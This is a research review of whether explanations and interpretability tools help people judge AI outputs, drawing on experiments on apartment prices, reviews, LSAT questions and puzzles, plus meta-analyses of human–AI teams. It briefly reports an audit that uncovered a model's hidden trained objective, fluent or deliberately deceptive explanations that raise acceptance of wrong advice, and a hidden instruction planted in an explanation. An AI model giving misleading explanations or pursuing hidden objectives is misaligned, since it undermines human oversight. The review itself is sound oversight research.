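# Do explanations and interpretability tools improve human judgment of AI models?

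## What it means for a tool to improve judgment

An explanation is information, given with a model's output, about why the model produced that output or why it is right. An interpretability tool is a method for learning what a model represents or how it works by reading or changing its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing an input. Designers of decision software add explanations hoping they will help doctors and loan officers tell good recommendations from bad ones. Safety researchers use interpretability tools to look for faults that a model's ordinary outputs might not reveal. Both groups expect people to judge models more accurately with these aids than without them, but the evidence for this is mixed.

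Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that people who saw explanations accepted more of a model's advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. An audit of a language model had a better result. Three of the four teams that investigated the model worked out the hidden objective its developers had trained it to pursue. The two findings are hard to compare because participants in the advice experiment judged whether single answers were right, while the auditors looked for a fault in the model as a whole. We also can't credit the auditors' tools with the three successes without knowing how the same people would have done without them.

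### Three judgments about a model

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a film review that opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. A model wrongly classifies the review as positive, and the explanation highlights the opening praise. This kind of highlighting is a feature attribution. Software scores how much each part of the input affected the output and colours the highest-scoring parts.

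A reader of the highlighted review may want to know whether the label is right. The highlighting helps little with that and may do harm, because someone who reads only the coloured phrases will miss the verdict at the end. A tester may want to predict what the model would do with a different input, such as the same review with its last sentence moved to the top. The highlighted phrases are useful evidence for this prediction if those phrases actually drove the output. People's ability to make such predictions is called simulatability. The engineer responsible for the model may want to know whether it has a general fault, such as a tendency to ignore how reviews end. One review cannot settle that, but the same pattern of highlighting across a few hundred misclassified reviews might.

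The same explanation can mislead people about a particular label and still help someone debug the model. Fok and Weld doubt that most explanations help with individual decisions, but they allow that an accurate account of a model's reasoning may well be useful for debugging it or predicting how it will generalise.

Interpretability tools mostly serve testers and engineers. One example is the sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into features, each meant to stand for one recognisable concept. An investigator runs a large body of text through the model and records the activations. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct each set of activations using only a few features from a large set. The investigator then reads the passages that activate each feature most strongly and labels the feature. In the film-review model, one feature might respond to praise for special effects,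 and the investigator could suppress it to see whether the classification changes. The label is an inference from examples, so people can misread a feature just as they can misread a highlighted phrase.

### Feeling informed and being right

Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking people how well they understood the model, how much they trust it or how satisfied they are. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated visualisations from explainable-AI software, with and without an added explanation by a language model. Adding the explanation raised perceived understanding by an estimated 0.35 and perceived trust by 0.26. These ratings don't measure accuracy, the share of judgments that are correct, because a person who has confidently misunderstood a chart can rate it as highly as someone who has understood it. Measuring accuracy requires cases where the experimenter knows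 the right answer.

In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations help people notice a system's weakness. They gave a system that answers questions about images either full-colour or greyscale versions, so they knew when it lacked information about colour. They expected explanations to make this limitation easier to see, but explanations generally raised participants' opinion of the system's competence, regardless of how well it performed.

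A person's confidence can fail to match their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 master's students solve visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. Each student answered alone, then saw a model's answer, then an explanation of it, and could revise at each step. The explanation was either a written rationale or a heatmap of the image regions that most affected the model's output.

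| Stage | Accuracy | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the model's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the model's answer improved the students' accuracy but not their confidence, while the explanation raised only their confidence. When a student had initially disagreed with the model and the model was wrong, the student was right 33.7% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. The study was small, and no students took a third look without an explanation, so some of the added confidence may have come from looking again. Even so, an evaluation that measured only confidence would have counted the explanations as a success.

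Trust is also a flawed measure because people do not always act on it. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) distinguish trust, an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is following or overriding its recommendations. People may follow a system they distrust because they are short of time, or override one they trust because they are sure of their own skill. After reviewing 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) concluded in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a model when they should. A person can trust a system greatly merely because it tends to agree with her.

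### The same judge without the tool

Accuracy alone is not enough to show that a tool works. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more often the same person judges correctly with the tool than without it. Uplift depends on what the tool is compared with. In a second experiment with visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues divided 100 students into five groups. Students working alone got 24.6% right. The other four groups had help from a model. One saw only the model's answer, while the others also saw a written explanation, a heatmap or the model's probabilities. These four groups got between 53.5% and 60.5% right and did not differ significantly from one another. Students who saw explanations therefore did much better than students working alone, but there was no detectable benefit from adding explanations to the model's answer.

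The comparison also has to use the same judge with and without the tool, because a tool may help one judge more than another. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had two language models, as judges, predict another model's answers to altered questions, with and without that model's explanation of its original answer. On average, the explanations raised accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger judge, which had less room to improve. Comparing a strong judge with a tool to a weak judge without one would confuse the tool's value with the judge's skill.

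### The arithmetic of accepting advice

For decisions with two options, such as approving or refusing a loan, a short calculation shows what an explanation has to achieve. Let p be the model's accuracy, a the share of its right answers that the judge accepts, and b the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepts. The rate b measures overreliance.

The final decision is correct in two situations. The judge may accept a right answer, which happens in p·a of all cases. Or the judge may reject a wrong answer, which happens in (1−p)(1−b) of all cases, and with only two options the rejection leaves the correct one. Adding them gives

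joint accuracy = p·a + (1−p)(1−b).

If an explanation changes the acceptance rate by Δa for right answers and Δb for wrong ones, joint accuracy changes by p·Δa − (1−p)·Δb, where p is how often the model is right. The explanation therefore helps only if p·Δa is larger than (1−p)·Δb.

An explanation might raise a, the share of right answers the judge accepts, from 0.90 to 0.95, and b, the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, from 0.40 to 0.60. If the model is right in 80 cases out of 100, the judge without the explanation accepts 72 of the 80 right answers and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones, making 84 correct decisions. With the explanation, the judge accepts 76 right answers and rejects 8 wrong ones, which is still 84. The same change in behaviour would increase the number of correct decisions if the model were right more than 80% of the time, and reduce it if the model were right less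 often.

| Model alone (p) | Judge without the explanation | Judge with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | 73% |
| 80% | 84% | 84% |
| 95% | 88.5% | 92.25% |

With the 95% model, an experimenter would correctly report that the explanation raised accuracy by almost four points, but the judge has become worse at catching errors and the pair still does worse than the model alone. Complementary performance is a stricter standard, which requires the person and the model together to do better than either alone. In their survey of earlier experiments, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations had raised accuracy mostly where the model was much better than the people. In one of these experiments, on spotting deceptive reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the model 87.0% and the two together 74.6%. The people improved by moving towards the model's answers, but using the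 model alone would have been more accurate.

In the extreme case, a judge cannot tell right advice from wrong, so a and b are equal. Schoeffer and colleagues show that such a judge's expected accuracy still rises as they accept more advice, as long as the model is better than chance. With a model that is right 70% of the time, a judge who accepts half of the recommendations at random will be right 50% of the time, and one who accepts 90% will be right 66% of the time. The maximum is 70%, when the judge accepts everything. Any explanation that makes people more compliant will therefore appear to improve their decisions, until they accept every recommendation and contribute no judgment of their own.

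A gain in accuracy also doesn't show how people achieved it. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two explanations that each raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60% when they work with a model that is right 70% of the time. With the first, people accept only 30% of the model's recommendations, all of them correct. With the second, they accept 90%, including every wrong one. An overseer trying to catch errors would want the first explanation and should reject the second, but the two look the same unless the experimenter separately reports how often people accept correct recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones.

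The more accurate the model, the less a person can improve on it. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge who rejects 20 of its 100 recommendations cannot beat it. Even if the judge catches all ten mistakes, the other ten rejections replace correct answers with wrong ones.

There are two reasonable objections to b as a measure. First, Fok and Weld object to grading people by outcomes they could not have known. If a person is right 60% of the time and a model 99.999% of the time, deferring to the model is sensible even in the rare case where it errs. This is a good reason not to blame the person, but an experimenter still needs the rate across many cases to see what an explanation did. Second, Raees and Papangelis note, drawing on earlier work, that a judge may agree with a wrong answer because she would have made the same mistake alone. Overreliance then includes errors that the model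 did not cause. Experimenters can separate these from the errors it did cause by recording the judge's own answer before she sees the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments in their review did.

With more than two options, the judge must not only reject a wrong answer but also find the right one. We therefore replace the term (1−b) with a recovery rate, the share of the model's errors that the judge corrects. Cohen and colleagues measured this rate in a third experiment, on logic questions from the American law school admission test, where explanations did help. The model was right on six questions out of ten. Students who saw only its answers accepted 62.5% of the right ones and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 0.6 × 0.625 + 0.4 × 0.275 = 48.5%. Students who also saw the model's explanations accepted 89.2% of the right answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones, for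 an accuracy of 72.5%. Both rates rose, so the gain did not come from compliance alone.

That is a gain of 24 points, which put the students well above the model's own 60%. But the result rests on groups of 20 students and ten questions, and no group worked without the model, so the experiment cannot establish full complementary performance. The students still missed over half of the model's errors. They also gave these explanations the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust, so ratings can agree with accuracy, but confirming this required measuring accuracy as well.

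Studies in which auditors search a whole model for faults also need to count both correct detections and false positives. A tool that makes auditors more willing to report a fault will lead them to catch more flawed models, but also to judge more sound models faulty. To measure both effects, experimenters have to include some models without faults.

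## Apartment prices: seeing inside a model and missing its mistakes

A linear regression is about the easiest model to explain. It multiplies each input by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results, so anyone who sees the coefficients sees the whole model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing the coefficients helps people judge the model's outputs. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The team registered its hypotheses publicly before collecting the data. The work is several years old and deals only with simple models, but it remains useful because the coefficients completely and correctly describe how the model works, so a misleading explanation cannot be the reason when people judge badly.

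### One model, four presentations

For the first experiment, the team recruited 1,250 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Every participant saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area and how many bedrooms and bathrooms it had. The model used either two or all eight of these facts, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predicted price. These combinations made four groups, and a fifth group had no model.

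The two-feature and eight-feature models each explained 82% of the variation in selling prices. The researchers built them to give the same rounded price for every ordinary apartment in the test. Any difference in behaviour between the four groups therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

The visible model with two features added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. Participants first practised on ten apartments and learned the real selling price of each. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

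The last two apartments were unusual. Apartment 11 had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the two-feature model valued it at $1.19 million, although it had sold for about $650,000. The researchers invented apartment 12, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model's formula gives 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, and participants in all four groups saw a prediction of $1.5 million. This apartment had no sale price, but $1.5 million is plainly too much.

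### Predicting the model, following it and correcting it

These are the groups' average errors on the ten ordinary apartments in the first experiment, as reported in the version of the study published in 2021.

| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's price | Distance of own estimate from the model's price | Error of own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible coefficients | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
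| Eight features, visible coefficients | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden coefficients | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden coefficients | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the two-feature sum predicted the model's output much better than the other three groups did, by about 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect. Seeing the coefficients helped only when there were few of them, and the group that saw all eight did worst.

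Being better at predicting the model's prices did not lead people to make better use of them. The model's error on these apartments averaged about $180,000, less than any group's, so participants would have done better to accept its prices than to adjust them. The team had expected people's prices to stay closer to those of the visible two-feature model than to those of the hidden eight-feature one, but the gaps, $155,000 and $151,000, did not differ significantly. People who saw how the two-feature model worked reported more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but that difference disappeared when the team repeated the experiment. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), a later experiment on forecasting demand for bicycles, also found no significant difference in accuracy between people who saw inside the model and people who did not.

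Participants who saw the model's coefficients corrected less of its error on apartment 12. They priced the apartment at roughly $1.4 million on average, compared with $1.3 million for those who did not see them. The effect was small, about 0.2 standard deviations. In the second experiment, 750 new participants saw the same apartments with prices divided by ten to match typical American prices, and the effect was about 0.3 standard deviations.

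The result for apartment 11 is less clear. Estimates from the four groups were about equally far from the model's price, yet people who saw the coefficients ended up further from the real selling price, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The measure may partly explain this mismatch. The team used absolute distance from the model's price, which treats an estimate $200,000 above an inflated price as just as good a correction as one $200,000 below it. The fourth experiment used a signed difference instead. People with no model priced apartment 11 more accurately than people with one, so the model's price pulled estimates upwards whether or not its workings were visible.

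Participants who couldn't see the model's coefficients underestimated its prices for the unusual apartments, apparently because they assumed it would account for the odd layout. Those who could see the calculation predicted the model's prices more accurately, but they were less likely to treat those prices as errors.

### Overload or anchoring

The third experiment, with 1,000 new participants, began as a check on how the team had measured following. Participants estimated all twelve prices before they learned that a model existed. They then saw the model and could revise. If u₁ is a person's first estimate, u₂ the final one and m the model's price, the weight they gave its advice is

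|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|,

which is 0 for someone who ignores the model and 1 for someone who adopts its price.

People gave the visible two-feature model an average weight of 0.64 and the hidden eight-feature model 0.60, again not a significant difference. But when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues analyzed visibility separately from the number of features, they found that people gave significantly more weight to a model whose coefficients they could see. That should usually help on ordinary apartments. In the first experiment, though, people who saw the coefficients made estimates slightly further from the model's price, so the four experiments are inconsistent on whether visibility alone makes people follow a good model.

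Surprisingly, people who could see the model's coefficients now corrected its errors on unusual apartments about as well as everyone else, and better than such people had in the first two experiments. The team offered two possible reasons. The first was information overload. A screen full of numbers may keep people from noticing that an apartment is odd, and participants in the third experiment had already studied every apartment without that distraction. The second was anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate near a number already in view. In the first two experiments, that number was the participant's own guess at the model's price. People who could see the coefficients guessed higher, closer to the model's mistaken price.

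A fourth experiment, with 800 participants, separated the two. The team dropped the step in which people guessed the model's price, so they had no such guess to anchor on. For the unusual apartments, half the participants also saw a red message pointing out the strange combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account. All participants used the two-feature model. The test included apartment 12 and an even odder invented apartment with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

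| Average estimate | 726 sq ft (model: $1.5 million) | 350 sq ft (model: $1.1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible coefficients, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Hidden coefficients, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Visible coefficients, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Hidden coefficients, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, participants who saw the coefficients again gave estimates closer to the model's inflated price than those who didn't. The gap was $110,000 for both apartments, or between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations, so anchoring on one's own guess cannot be the whole cause. With the warning, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment. For the smaller one it fell to $50,000 and was no longer statistically significant, but a fall of that size could be due to chance.

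These results fit the overload account, but they also fit others. The warning directed people's attention, but it also gave them a reason to distrust the price. Some participants may have noticed the three bathrooms and accepted $1.5 million because they could see how the bathrooms added up to it. A warning would have helped them too. The two-feature model also showed people only two coefficients and a subtraction, which is not much information to cause overload. If the amount of detail were the problem, people should have missed the odd layout more often with eight coefficients than with two. The team saw no strong effect of the number of features on error correction, which is why they left the eight-feature model out of the fourth experiment.

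Evidence from the first two experiments supports the overload explanation. People who saw eight coefficients were worst at predicting the model's prices, and their own estimates were furthest from the model's and had the largest errors. However, the team ran these comparisons only after seeing the data, and in the first experiment the groups' errors differed by at most about $16,000, roughly 1% of the average price.

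Visible coefficients do not seem to have simply made people more compliant. Compliance would have brought their estimates closer to the model's on ordinary apartments too, and in the first two experiments it did not. Some displays do increase compliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed 67.8% of correct advice with one display and 77.4% with another, while the share of wrong advice they successfully overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%.

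A narrower version of the overload account, that explanations draw attention away from the case itself, seems more plausible to test. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not record where participants looked or ask them to think aloud. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked eye movements and found that adding explanations moved participants' relative attention away from the shift plan and towards the AI's advice about it, though the time they spent on each area did not reliably change.

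### Laypeople and a linear model

The participants were laypeople paid a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50, so they earned nothing extra for being accurate. An estate agent would probably notice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms without a red message. All the evidence on error correction comes from three apartments that the model overpriced for the same reason. People might react differently to a price that was too low or to an error with a less visible cause.

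Using a linear model rules out unfaithful explanations, but we can infer little from the results about neural networks, which have far too many weights for anyone to read. Designers have to select or summarise what they show about a neural network, and that selection can mislead people in ways that a complete list of coefficients cannot.

Transparency did help the researchers who ran this study. They read the model's coefficients, saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed apartments to exploit this weakness. They were specialists looking for a general fault, which is a different job from pricing one apartment after another.

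### Answering before seeing the model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested asking people for their own prediction before showing them the model's. Their third experiment supports this only indirectly, because they did not randomly assign people to estimate before or after seeing the model's prediction. They inferred the benefit by comparing it with earlier experiments, which also differed in having longer practice and an extra guessing step.

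Other researchers have compared the two orders directly, with mixed results. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, reports that people relied less on wrong advice when they recorded their own judgment first. It also cites two earlier experiments, one that found a marginal gain in accuracy and one that detected no difference. According to the review of earlier work in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), experts who judge first use an AI's advice less even when the AI is more accurate than they are. They would then reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so whether judging first helps overall would depend on how good the model is.

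First estimates may not stay independent of the model for long, either. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated an apartment's price, saw the model, revised their estimate and moved on to the next apartment. Those who could see the two-feature sum soon gave first estimates close to the model's price, apparently because they had learned the coefficients and begun to apply them. The team therefore collected all twelve first estimates before introducing the model.

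In Cohen and colleagues' staged experiment with visual puzzles, students gave their own answer before seeing the model's. Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy, but the explanation then raised only their confidence. The 27 students, whose average age was 27, were taking master's degrees in science and technology. They worked through two blocks of up to eight puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet provided answers and written explanations in one block, and DCNet, a network trained on this type of puzzle, provided answers and heatmaps in the other. A block ended early once a student's first answer had differed from the model's four times. Unlike the apartment participants, the students had a reason to try, because they earned 10 shekels for each correct answer.

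Students saw on screen that the model's past accuracy was about 76%. But the published percentages imply that the model was right in only 108 of the 206 cases where a student's first answer differed from the model's. In those 108 cases, students were correct 70 times after seeing the model's answer and 67 times after seeing the explanation. In the other 98 cases, where the model was wrong, the explanation did not change their accuracy. The researchers had not calculated beforehand how many students they would need, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

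The students' initial confidence had a much clearer influence on whether they took the model's advice. Students who were least sure of their first answer switched to the model's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those who were most sure. The link held after the researchers controlled for whether the student and the model were right, so confident students were resisting good advice as well as bad.

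## Review and logic questions: explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong advice

The model in the apartment experiments was more accurate than its users on ordinary apartments, so explanations had little chance to help them catch its errors. To study people and models that were more evenly matched, Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people and gave most of them advice from models that were about as accurate as they were. Some participants judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, some did the same with book reviews, and others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

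### Why the model was no better than the people

Bansal and colleagues surveyed eight earlier reports that people decide better when a model explains its advice, including one from the apartment experiments. Seven had complete figures, and in all seven the model alone did better than the person and model together. When people guessed whether someone had a high income, they were right 65% of the time alone and 73% with the model, which was right 75% of the time on its own. On a task about the nutritional content of food, people scored 46% alone and 74% with the model, which scored 75% on its own. None of these experiments showed that people could tell the model's good answers from its bad ones.

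A person who is much less accurate than the model can also correct few of its mistakes, because they will probably get most of the same cases wrong, along with many that the model gets right.

Bansal and colleagues selected reviews and questions so that the model would be about as accurate as people working without help. In pilot tests, people classified 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews correctly, and answered 67% of the LSAT questions correctly. The team then chose 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews, with the model right on 42 of each (84%), and 20 LSAT questions, with the model right on 13 (65%).

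Participants also had a financial reason not to follow the model blindly. They earned five cents for each review they classified correctly, plus a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or a dollar for accuracy above 95%. Someone who accepted all of the model's answers would score 84% and miss both bonuses. After each review, participants learned whether they had been right, so they could find out how reliable the model was.

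Around 100 people worked under each condition, but this design limits the evidence on how people handle wrong advice to 23 model mistakes, eight in each of the two sets of reviews and seven on the LSAT questions.

### Explaining one answer or two

In each task, one group worked alone. The other groups saw the model's answer and its confidence, a percentage that estimated how likely the answer was to be right. These groups differed in what else they saw.

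| Display | Added to the model's answer and confidence |
|---|---|
| Confidence only | Nothing |
| One-answer explanation | Reasons for the model's answer |
| Two-answer explanation | Reasons for the model's answer and for its second choice |
| Adaptive explanation | Reasons for one answer when the model was confident, and for two when it was not |

For the reviews, the reasons were words highlighted by a feature-attribution program called LIME. People in the pilot had complained about the quality of the highlights, so another group saw adaptive explanations, in which one of the researchers had picked the most convincing phrase for each side.

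No program could write good explanations for the LSAT questions at the time, so a researcher adapted them from a test-preparation book. The book explained only the correct answers, so the researcher wrote arguments for the other choices in the same tone and at about the same length. As a result, the model's wrong answers came with arguments as fluent as those for its right ones.

The confidence percentage shown to participants was quite informative on its own. The team split each set of reviews in half at the model's median confidence, about 89%. The model was right on 24 of the 25 reviews above the median and 18 of the 25 below it, so seven of its eight mistakes were in the less confident half. An explanation was worth adding only if it helped people more than the percentage alone did.

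No type of explanation improved people's accuracy by a statistically significant margin over showing them only the model's answer and confidence. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw a one-answer explanation. The results on book reviews and LSAT questions had the same pattern. In all three tasks, every group with help from the model, including the group that saw no explanations, achieved complementary performance, meaning it did better than both the people working alone and the model.

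The totals looked flat partly because they combined two opposite changes. Bansal and colleagues found that one-answer explanations raised people's accuracy when the model was right but, for beer reviews and LSAT questions, lowered it when the model was wrong. If a model is right 84% of the time, a one-point gain on its right answers cancels a loss of about five points on its wrong ones.

Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about them, people who saw one-answer explanations did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found the model's mistakes on these reviews obvious and learned to rely on it less. But they also report that the model's errors overlapped with people's own errors more on book reviews than in the other tasks, which is hard to reconcile with that account. They did not report significance tests for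 the split between right and wrong advice. Two of their three tasks support the claim that explanations raise acceptance of wrong advice, each with a small number of model mistakes.

In the pilot, people who were also shown reasons for the opposite answer were less likely to follow the model when it was wrong, but they also benefited less when it was right. The team designed adaptive explanations to reduce the harm from wrong advice while keeping the benefit of right advice. These explanations made people agree with the model less often when its confidence was low, but accuracy did not improve significantly on any task.

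Part of the reason is that the model was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews in the less confident half. Being more suspicious of all 25 helps only if people can tell the seven wrong answers from the right ones. In the more confident half, people had to find the model's single mistake, and the adaptive display showed them only reasons to agree with the model.

Replacing LIME's highlights with phrases chosen by a researcher did not significantly improve accuracy either, so poor highlighting cannot be the whole problem. This was another case of people preferring a display that did not make them more accurate. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the researcher's phrases said the model's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. On book reviews, the figures were 65% and 49%. Bansal and colleagues had not planned these comparisons in advance.

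Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the model. The team coded a sample of participants' written accounts of how they worked. Among those who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but 5% said they used them to check the model's reasoning. Another 9% said the highlights let them skim the review. Skimming could make a reader miss the verdict at the end of Fok and Weld's film review.

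The interface may have encouraged participants to accept the model's advice, right or wrong, because it showed them the model's answer before they had formed their own. In the review tasks, it also placed the highlights directly on the text they had to judge. The participants were laypeople doing short tasks online, and Bansal and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to specialists such as doctors.

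### Explanations written by language models

Highlighted words are a rather crude explanation. A language model can write a fluent argument for any answer, right or wrong, much as the researcher did for the LSAT questions.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested such arguments on 320 people. Participants read a short profile and decided whether a student would pass a course, or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted the answer for each profile. One group saw only the prediction, while three others also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral style, a persuasive style or a style of "propaganda and logical fallacies". GPT-4o's predictions were right about 67% to 69% of the time for students and 72% to 76% for incomes.

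The explanations often presented contrary evidence as support for the prediction. One profile described a 28-year-old manager who worked only 28 hours a week, which might suggest a lower income. The neutral explanation acknowledged this but added that executives often receive bonuses and stock options. The persuasive one suggested that her short week could mean a high hourly wage, and the propagandistic one praised the short week as a strategic choice. A reader would learn from all three why the prediction might be right but very little about why it might be wrong.

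Marusich and colleagues had expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and lower accuracy. No style of explanation significantly changed accuracy. People who saw neutral explanations followed the prediction significantly more often than people who saw the prediction alone. The increase for persuasive explanations fell just short of significance, and propagandistic explanations seemed to have less effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

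Marusich and colleagues then compared reliance on right and wrong predictions. People in every group followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they could partly tell them apart. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. This analysis was exploratory, and an experiment of this size could easily miss small changes in accuracy. For example, if a model is right 70% of the time and explanations make people accept both its right and wrong answers five percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by only two points.

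About 30% of participants were more accurate than the model when they saw only its prediction, as were 31% of those given neutral explanations. The share was 22.5% with persuasive explanations and 24% with propagandistic ones, but these differences were not significant. No group worked without a model, so the experiment cannot show how much the predictions themselves helped.

GPT-4o is also an old model. The team gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found that the explanations differed between styles in much the same way, but they did not test the newer explanations on people. Comparing the tone of the texts cannot show whether a stronger model's explanations would reveal its mistakes more clearly or hide them better.

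An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had similar results. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), 300 people predicted incomes or whether a defendant would reoffend. The explanations were short rules listing the facts that were enough to produce the model's prediction. People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but the rules did not significantly improve their ability to tell the two apart. Fluent prose from a language model and bare rules from an older program thus led to similar accuracy, although the prose may have been better at persuading people to agree.

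Marusich and colleagues summarise three experiments from 2025 that add to the concern about fluent explanations. Bo, Wan and Anderson gave people answers to LSAT questions from a language model that was equally likely to be right or wrong. People improved by 10% with its help, but the person and model together scored 4% below the model alone. Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read a language model's explanations tended to overestimate its accuracy. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Because the deception was deliberate, that experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary explanations mislead people.

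The main contrary evidence is a small experiment by Cohen and colleagues on LSAT questions, in which explanations helped students both when the model's answer was right and when it was wrong. Students without explanations saw only the model's answers, whereas Bansal and colleagues' comparison group also saw the model's confidence, a harder baseline to improve on. The difference could also come from the choice of questions. Still, Cohen and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that written explanations always increase reliance on both right and wrong advice.

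### Explanations that people barely read

All of these experiments rest on the assumption that people read the explanations. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) made the same assumption in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* but found that it was often false. They analysed 283 people's predictions of whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants gave an answer, saw advice from a system that was right 73% of the time, and then gave a final answer. Most also saw an explanation of which facts about the student had mattered most to the advice, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text that was not written by a language model.

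In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. To test attention, the team gave some participants an explanation containing a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of them did not follow it. The test was somewhat unfair because it used the easiest case in the set and the system's advice matched the first answer of every participant who took it, so they had little reason to read further.

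Their behaviour was sensible for someone trying to finish a task, but it is a problem for oversight. If people study an explanation only when the model disagrees with them, the explanation cannot help them with mistakes they share with the model. Across all groups, including one that saw no explanations, accuracy rose from 65.5% before the advice to 72.3% after it. The system's own accuracy was almost exactly the same, so participants could have done about as well by always accepting its advice.

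Making people spend longer on explanations may not be enough to improve their answers. Participants took about four times as long to give a final answer when they had a written explanation as when they had none. But 66.8% of final answers that took more than 20 seconds were right, compared with 75.1% of those that took less than two seconds. People probably spent longer on harder cases, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that reading made them worse. Still, time spent on an explanation is a poor measure of whether it helped.

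### Pooling the experiments

The result of any one of these experiments might depend on its particular tasks or participants. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate an average effect. To compare results measured on different scales, researchers often use Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

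Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23).

In October 2026, the same three researchers published an update restricted to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents searched for papers, decided which to include and extracted the results, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step. The agents found 420 suitable papers with 1,955 effect sizes, each a comparison between two scores. Nearly all the papers were new to the analysis, but the results followed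 the same pattern.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| g against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Effect sizes behind that figure | 370 | 1,955 |
| g against the better party alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect sizes behind that figure | 370 | 171 |

The figure of −0.35 comes from the few experiments that also tested the AI by itself, and it shrank to −0.20 when Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight experiments with unusual results. The two analyses therefore give no good reason to think that people have become worse at working with AI. They suggest that people and AI together still tend to do worse than the better of the two alone, even though AI systems have become far more capable.

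Bansal and colleagues' participants did better than this average, probably because their accuracy matched the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found that people and AI together did better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) found the same pattern with an AI that was right 73% of the time on two tasks. On identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, human oversight will become harder as models become more accurate than the people who check them.

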